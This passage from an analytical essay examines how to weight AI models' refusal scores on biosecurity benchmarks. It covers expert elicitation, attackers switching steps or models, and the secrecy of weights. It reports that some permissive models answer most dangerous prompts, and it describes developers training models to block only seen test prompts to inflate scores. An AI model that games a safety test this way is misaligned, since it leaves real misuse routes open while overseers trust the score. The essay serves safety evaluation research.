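For biology, then, most of the weights would have to come from experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how to ask them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks and, for one of them, asked nine specialists how AI would change each part. For every number, each specialist gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The group then discussed its differences and answered again. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence, and the nuclear power industry also relies on expert elicitation.

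Murray and colleagues asked the specialists for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before, which allows for the correlation between steps described earlier. The specialists disagreed much less about these probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage done. That favours criticality weights over a full estimate of risk, since the weights don't require those quantities. But the gap in disagreement may arise partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Probabilities that look close can also imply very different weights. In a chain of necessary steps, estimates of 2% and 8% imply weights that differ by a factor of four.

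Some specialists were also much better than others at recognising their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether each specialist gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one specialist and 0.08 for another. One person's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

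The work is also slow. This one model required 50 sets of estimates from each person in each round, and Murray and colleagues say such a process takes weeks or months. To save time, they left out any step with a baseline success rate of at least 85%. This was sensible, because perfect help could raise success at such a step by no more than 18% in relative terms. Asking the same four-part question about all 117 tasks in the Biothreat Benchmark would require 468 numbers from each expert in each round.

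A language model can produce these estimates much faster than human experts. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts varied less among themselves than the humans did, which may reflect a lack of diversity more than real agreement. A range of weights based on them could easily be too narrow.

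Experts on a panel can agree and still be wrong, so researchers assess accuracy by looking at calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) defines someone who gives 25% intervals as well calibrated if the true value falls inside them 25% of the time. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts from many fields, all on questions with known answers. The true values clustered at the extreme ends of the experts' ranges, which means the ranges were too narrow.

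They also found that where the truth fell within an expert's range depended much more on the question than on the expert. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. So the experts tended to err in the same direction as each other, too high on some questions and too low on others.

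A panel that overrates the difficulty of one step and underrates another will distort the step weights. Recruiting more experts of the same kind would do little to correct this and might make the panel more confident about the wrong bottleneck. Experts in the trial with 153 novices similarly misjudged which laboratory tasks would be hard.

Testing the experts helps to some extent. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies in which experts also answered questions with known answers from their own fields, so researchers could give more weight to those who did well. (These weights apply to experts, not to prompts.) On questions not used to set the weights, this beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies.

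A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests keeping the method simple. With eight experts and 20 test questions, plain performance weights cut the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights tuned to perform best on the test questions put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing. Dawes found much the same for fitted weights.

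The accuracy of a panel's estimate also depends on how researchers combine the experts' answers. Cooke and colleagues describe a question about food testing that they put to 48 experts. The average of the best guesses was 533, but the true value was 200. Combining the experts' full ranges and then taking the midpoint of the result gave an answer close to 200. Across all the studies, errors from averaging best guesses were typically 1.46 times as large as errors from combining full ranges with every expert counted equally. A panel that records only one number per step therefore loses accuracy that it could have kept with little extra effort.

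It is hard to test experts on attack pathways because few steps have a known success rate for novices, and nobody is going to measure the most dangerous ones. Trials on harmless laboratory work could supply some test questions. An expert who predicts those results well is probably a better judge of other laboratory steps than one who doesn't, but it is unknown how far that skill carries over to the rest of an attack.

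### Scoring under a range of weights

Uncertain weights can still be useful if testers follow the OECD's advice and show how much the results depend on them. Testers would give each step a lowest and a highest plausible weight instead of a single one, and calculate each model's score across the whole range.

The invented example below has three steps, J, K and L. Step J has a weight of 1. Experts think K should count between one and three times as much as J. They disagree widely about L, with estimates ranging from one to ten times as much as J.

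| | Refusals on J | Refusals on K | Refusals on L | Plain average | Score across the range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 90% | 60% | 82% | 65% to 85% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 80% | 90% | 83% | 82% to 88% |
| Model 3 | 75% | 70% | 55% | 67% | 58% to 68% |

The plain average doesn't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, but the ranges show that Model 1's score depends heavily on the disputed weight and Model 2's hardly does. With a pass mark of 80%, Model 2 would pass and Model 3 would fail whatever the experts decided, while Model 1's result would depend on the weights they chose.

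It would be a mistake to read the ranking off the ranges alone. The ranges for Models 1 and 3 overlap, yet Model 1 refuses more on every step and so scores higher under any weights. Testers have to compare two models under the same weights. If $R_k^{(1)}$ and $R_k^{(2)}$ are the refusal rates of Models 1 and 2 on step $k$, Model 2 ranks higher whenever

$$\sum_k w_k \left(R_k^{(2)} - R_k^{(1)}\right) > 0$$

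This comes to $30w_L - 10w_K - 15 > 0$. Even if K has its highest weight of 3, Model 2 is ahead as long as L counts more than 1.5 times as much as J. The experts therefore only need to decide whether L is clearly harder than J, not whether it deserves a weight of five or ten. Importance measures can support this sort of coarse judgement.

The highest and lowest possible weighted averages are easy to calculate. The average moves in only one direction as any one weight increases, so its extremes occur where every weight is at one end of its range. A test with ten steps has about a thousand such combinations, which a computer can check quickly. It is harder to get a refusal rate for each step. The Biothreat Benchmark's structure links prompts to tasks, but BioTIER's labels don't record which step an answer would help with.

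Testers could also score the models under each expert's weights separately and report how often each ranking holds. Murray and colleagues similarly draw all the numbers in each run of their risk simulations from one expert, so that an expert who thinks every step is easy is represented consistently throughout the run. A ranking that holds for 14 of 15 experts deserves more trust than one that holds for eight. But experts tend to be overconfident and to err in the same direction, so the true weights may lie outside the range of their answers. A careful tester would widen the ranges and check whether the ranking still holds.

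Wider ranges for the weights don't account for attack routes missing from the attack tree, or for the error in refusal rates based on a few prompts per step. Very wide ranges are also uninformative. If the experts can't rule out that any one step matters far more than all the others, one model is certain to score at least as high as another only if it refuses at least as often on every step, which readers can see from the refusal rates alone.

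## How attackers and developers would respond to weighted scores

Experts can only set weights for the attackers and safeguards they know about. Once a weighted score is in use, attackers can change their route when a model refuses to help with a step, and developers can redesign their safeguards to raise the score.

### Attackers who choose their route

The US Department of Homeland Security had trouble modeling adaptable attackers in 2006, when it completed a computer-based assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents. Experts supplied a probability for each stage of a hypothetical attack, including the attackers' decisions, such as which target to choose. The department asked for an outside review, and the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had fixed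 the assessment's flaws.

The reviewers objected most strongly to treating terrorists' decisions like natural disasters, because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can study the defences and then pick a target. The National Research Council therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice rather than use an expert's guess as an input.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the review committee, use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate the problem with treating attackers' choices as random. Experts would have assigned one small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant, although al-Qaeda was not choosing at random. The committee suggested three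 kinds of model that work out what attackers would do from their goals and options. In one of them, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees it and picks the best remaining attack, and the defender responds with the resources that investment provided.

This criticism applies to criticality weights only where attackers can choose between steps. The committee accepted expert estimates of technical facts, and the difficulty of a step is closer to a technical fact than to an attacker's choice.

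Suppose an attack needs step S and either T or U, and the attacker has time to try only one of the two. In this invented example, a model's help raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 at S, from 0.3 to 0.8 at T, and from 0.2 to 0.7 at U. Experts expect 90% of attackers to choose T.

| What the model refuses | Chance of success if 90% always choose T | Chance of success if attackers pick the better route |
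|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.474 | 0.48 |
| T | 0.204 | 0.42 |
| U | 0.444 | 0.48 |
| T and U | 0.174 | 0.18 |
| S | 0.158 | 0.16 |

If attackers never switch to an alternative, refusing T cuts their chance of success by 57%, nearly as much as the 67% from refusing S. If they can switch, refusing T cuts it by only 12.5%, because U is almost as good as T, while refusing S still cuts it by 67%.

Supporters of weighting can therefore reply that a hard step with no substitute keeps its weight however attackers adapt. This reply depends on correctly judging that no substitute exists, and steps that can replace each other, such as T and U, need to be protected together.

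Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why a defender may also misjudge which alternative attackers prefer. Brown sat on the review committee too, so the paper is not independent support for the committee's criticism. In the paper's example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance. Without defences, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both.

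Defending only against B makes sense if the attacker learns nothing more. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A the four times in ten that it won't. Splitting the defences then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 from defending against B alone.

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, given everything the attacker might know. For a chatbot, this is a reason to protect every alternative to some extent, even if experts think one is much more attractive.

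Real attackers may not choose so well. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, for example, set the direction of its weapons work on a whim. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, assume that defenders act rationally but don't assume it of attackers. Instead, the defender estimates how likely the attacker is to make each choice in the circumstances. A score based on such estimates would usually fall between the two columns of the table. But with ten steps there are 1,024 combinations of steps that a model might refuse, and attackers could respond differently to each, so one weight per step can't capture their behaviour.

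### When another model will answer

Even if a step has no substitute, an attacker may be able to get help with it from another model. Marshall and colleagues counted how many of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts a person could get answered this way. They treated a prompt as answered if a model refused it in at most six of ten runs.

| Models the person can use | Dangerous prompts answered |
|---|---|
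| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 379 (95.2%) |
| Two permissive models | 384 (96.5%) |
| Six permissive models | 388 (97.5%) |
| Four leading closed models, July 2026 | About 60% |

Adding models beyond the sixth made no difference, because all 52 models usually refused the remaining ten prompts. Among the four closed models, using Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as GPT-5.5 increased the number of prompts answered by 9.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 added no more. Combining models therefore helped much less than finding a single permissive one.

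This affects what a weight means. Let $g_i$ be the attacker's gain from an answer to prompt $i$, and $a_i$ the chance of getting an equally good answer elsewhere. One model's refusal is then worth

$$w_i = g_i\,(1 - a_i)$$

If $a_i$ is 0.975 for every prompt, each refusal prevents only a fortieth of the gain. But the score doesn't change, because the factor $1 - a_i$ is the same for every prompt and cancels out of the weighted average. A model could therefore score 95% even though its refusals provided almost no protection. Weights can show which refusals to prioritize, but not how much protection those refusals provide.

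The formula can produce a useless score if availability differs between prompts. If any answer from another model is good enough, all the weight goes to the ten prompts that no model usually answers. Every model refused each of these at least seven times in ten, so all of them would score 70% or more, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused only 5.6% of the full set.

Weights based on availability would also let each developer argue that its refusals don't matter because other developers' models will answer. If every developer argued this, none would refuse. The shared minimum standard that Marshall and colleagues want would avoid this, because an attacker gains nothing by switching models once all the leading ones refuse a given kind of question.

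In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The 97.5% figure probably overstates how much useful help is available elsewhere, because BioTIER doesn't check whether answers are correct. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) reserves its highest level of risk for information that adds significantly to what is already widely available. By that standard, the most capable model's refusals matter most on hard questions that weaker models get wrong. To weight prompts this way, testers would have to compare the quality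 of answers from many models.

The scoring weights would also need regular updates, because weaker models catch up. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones, and writes that they already seem to match or surpass closed models in some domains. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. A step's weight might therefore be out of date within months if it assumes that only one company's model can supply the answer.

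### Where developers would put their effort

No one has published a biology score of this kind, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would respond to weights. But they already concentrate protection where their policies require it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, far fewer than Anthropic's most capable models did. Marshall and colleagues attribute gaps like this to the stricter protections that Anthropic's policy requires for those models. In their pilot of the Biothreat Benchmark, Ackerman and colleagues suggest that developers use the answers with the highest risk scores to choose topics for further safety training.

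The earlier test shows how weights might redirect this effort. It has 90 prompts about easy steps, each with a weight of 1, and ten about a hard step, each with a weight of 9. If the pass mark is 90%, a model scored with a plain average can answer any ten prompts and still pass, including all ten about the hard step. With the weighted average, it can answer only two prompts about the hard step, or 18 about the easy steps.

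The extra leniency on easy steps could be a benefit. Legitimate users ask about these steps too, and a developer under less pressure to block them could set its filters less strictly. Suppose a request has a chance $m$ of coming from an attacker. Let $w$ be the harm that a refusal prevents if it does, and $c$ the cost of turning away a legitimate user. Refusing is worthwhile when $mw$ is greater than $(1-m)c$, which means when

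$$m > \frac{c}{c+w}$$

If $c$ is 1, the developer should refuse requests about the hard step when the chance of misuse is above 10%, and requests about the easy steps only when it is above 50%. If every prompt had the average weight of 1.8, the cut-off would be 36% for both kinds of request. The developer would then turn away too many people asking about easy steps and help too many suspicious users with the hard step.

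Developers can do this only if their filters can tell the two kinds of request apart. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals depend mostly on wording, which suggests that many filters can't reliably make that distinction. Testers would still need a separate score for harmless prompts. Marshall and colleagues publish the two scores side by side partly to give developers a reason to do well on both.

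Developers don't necessarily need weights to reduce over-refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless prompts when its refusal score rose by 28 points. This is only one model and one test, but it shows that a developer can improve one score without lowering the other much.

The leniency is harmful if the weights are wrong, or if attackers move to the steps that developers have neglected. A shared set of weights could make this worse, because developers might all neglect the same topics. If they neglect different topics, an attacker at least has to find the right model. Marshall and colleagues warn that uniform safeguards could give every developer the same blind spots, and they want varied testing and regular revision of the categories. Shared blind spots are a minor concern while one permissive model answers 95% of the prompts, but they would become more serious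 if most developers adopted strong safeguards.

Weights also make it easier to train a model to pass the test without making it safer. In the example, ten prompts account for half the score, so a developer could gain 50 points by blocking those ten and anything worded like them. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers access to BioTIER creates this kind of risk, and they have withheld some prompts to detect it. If a model does much better on the prompts its developer has seen than on hidden ones about the same step, it has probably learned to block the familiar prompts rather than the step itself.

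Testers would need many hidden prompts about the most heavily weighted steps, because a model that refuses 80% of requests about a step would refuse every prompt in a set of ten about 11% of the time.

### What a public list of weights would reveal

A list of criticality weights would show attackers where experts expect them to fail. They could use it to decide which steps to seek help with first, or to look for a route that avoids the hardest ones.

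Brown and Cox give two examples of how attackers might use a published ranking of possible attacks. An attacker who expects defences against the top-ranked attacks, and expects the bottom-ranked ones to fail, might choose one from the middle. Publishing the ranking would then make it wrong. Another attacker, with no idea what will work, might choose the attack the experts rate most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack would then be the one that happens, even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

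They also argue that better information can make attackers less of a threat, because some will abandon plans they discover won't work. If the attacker in their earlier example can research both plans, the chance of any attack falls from 100% to 72%. But every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, which leaves the defender worse off.

How much harm a list of weights would do depends on how detailed it is. Anyone can already read that past weapons programmes lacked practical skill and good organisation, but a specialist panel's ranking of more than a hundred specific tasks would save an attacker much more effort. Lewis and colleagues note that many biological risks require several pieces of information. A list of weights would help someone decide which ones to look for.

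Researchers already withhold some details of their tests. Marshall and colleagues named all 52 models and published their scores, but hid the name of the theme that most of them failed to block. They give the full set of prompts only to people who request it for legitimate evaluation. Ackerman and colleagues published scores for broad categories but hid the name of the model, because it refused only 8.1% of the prompts and they thought publicising its performance could be hazardous. Naming a permissive model helps attackers choose which one to use, but they can find that out by trying a few. The name of an unprotected theme might be harder to discover and would remain useful to them if one model were fixed.

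In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to publish a useful test without revealing dangerous information. Their 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover topics close to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive and had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question. They removed 122 biosecurity questions and kept them as a private set.

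Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after Li and colleagues trained them to lose hazardous knowledge. This suggests that researchers can use safer questions in place of dangerous ones to measure a model's overall knowledge. Safe substitutes for weights are harder to find. A list that gave each substitute the same weight as the dangerous step it stood for could still help an attacker work out which steps matter, while a list with different weights would be misleading.

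### Secret weights and outside checking

Keeping the weights secret may also be difficult. If testers publish a model's refusal rate for each named step as well as its weighted score, readers can write one equation per model with the weights as unknowns. For a test with ten steps, accurate results from nine sufficiently different models would let readers calculate all the relative weights. Testers could prevent this by hiding the names of the steps or the refusal rates for individual steps, but then readers couldn't apply their own weights.

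Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Department of Homeland Security published only relative risks and left out the figure it had divided by to get them. The National Research Council says this made the results impossible to reproduce. The council's committee found mathematical and statistical errors that had corrupted the results, and asked for enough documentation to allow scientific peer review. Li and colleagues similarly complain that private tests limit research into measuring and reducing misuse.

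The same case shows that trusted outsiders can check secret work, though they may lack the power to get errors fixed. According to Parnell and colleagues, the Department of Homeland Security's report was originally classified as secret, and the government declassified parts of it so that the committee could publish its review. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the department promised to act on credible, substantiated recommendations. But Parnell and colleagues say that nothing in the department's updated 2008 assessment would have changed the committee's conclusions.

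A working group set up by the security nonprofit NTI and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI is trying to make biology tests reproducible without sharing dangerous details. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes plans for a common reporting template. Members come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. They are not allowed to share exact prompts or unpublished test content. They could agree on how testers should report the source and uncertainty of their weights, but these rules would prevent them from checking a secret list of weights.

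A small group of reviewers would need access to the weights, the prompts and the experts' reasons. These reviewers would need to be independent of both the developers and the experts who set the weights, though they might still share those experts' mistaken beliefs about which steps are hard. Developers could learn which topics carry the most weight, so that they know what to protect, without seeing the hidden prompts. The public would see neither the weights nor the prompts.

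If a ranking stays the same under all plausible weights, reviewers could report that, and readers wouldn't need to see the weights. If the ranking depends on one disputed weight, reviewers could say so, using a neutral label for the step, but readers would have to trust the reviewers' judgement about which weight is right.
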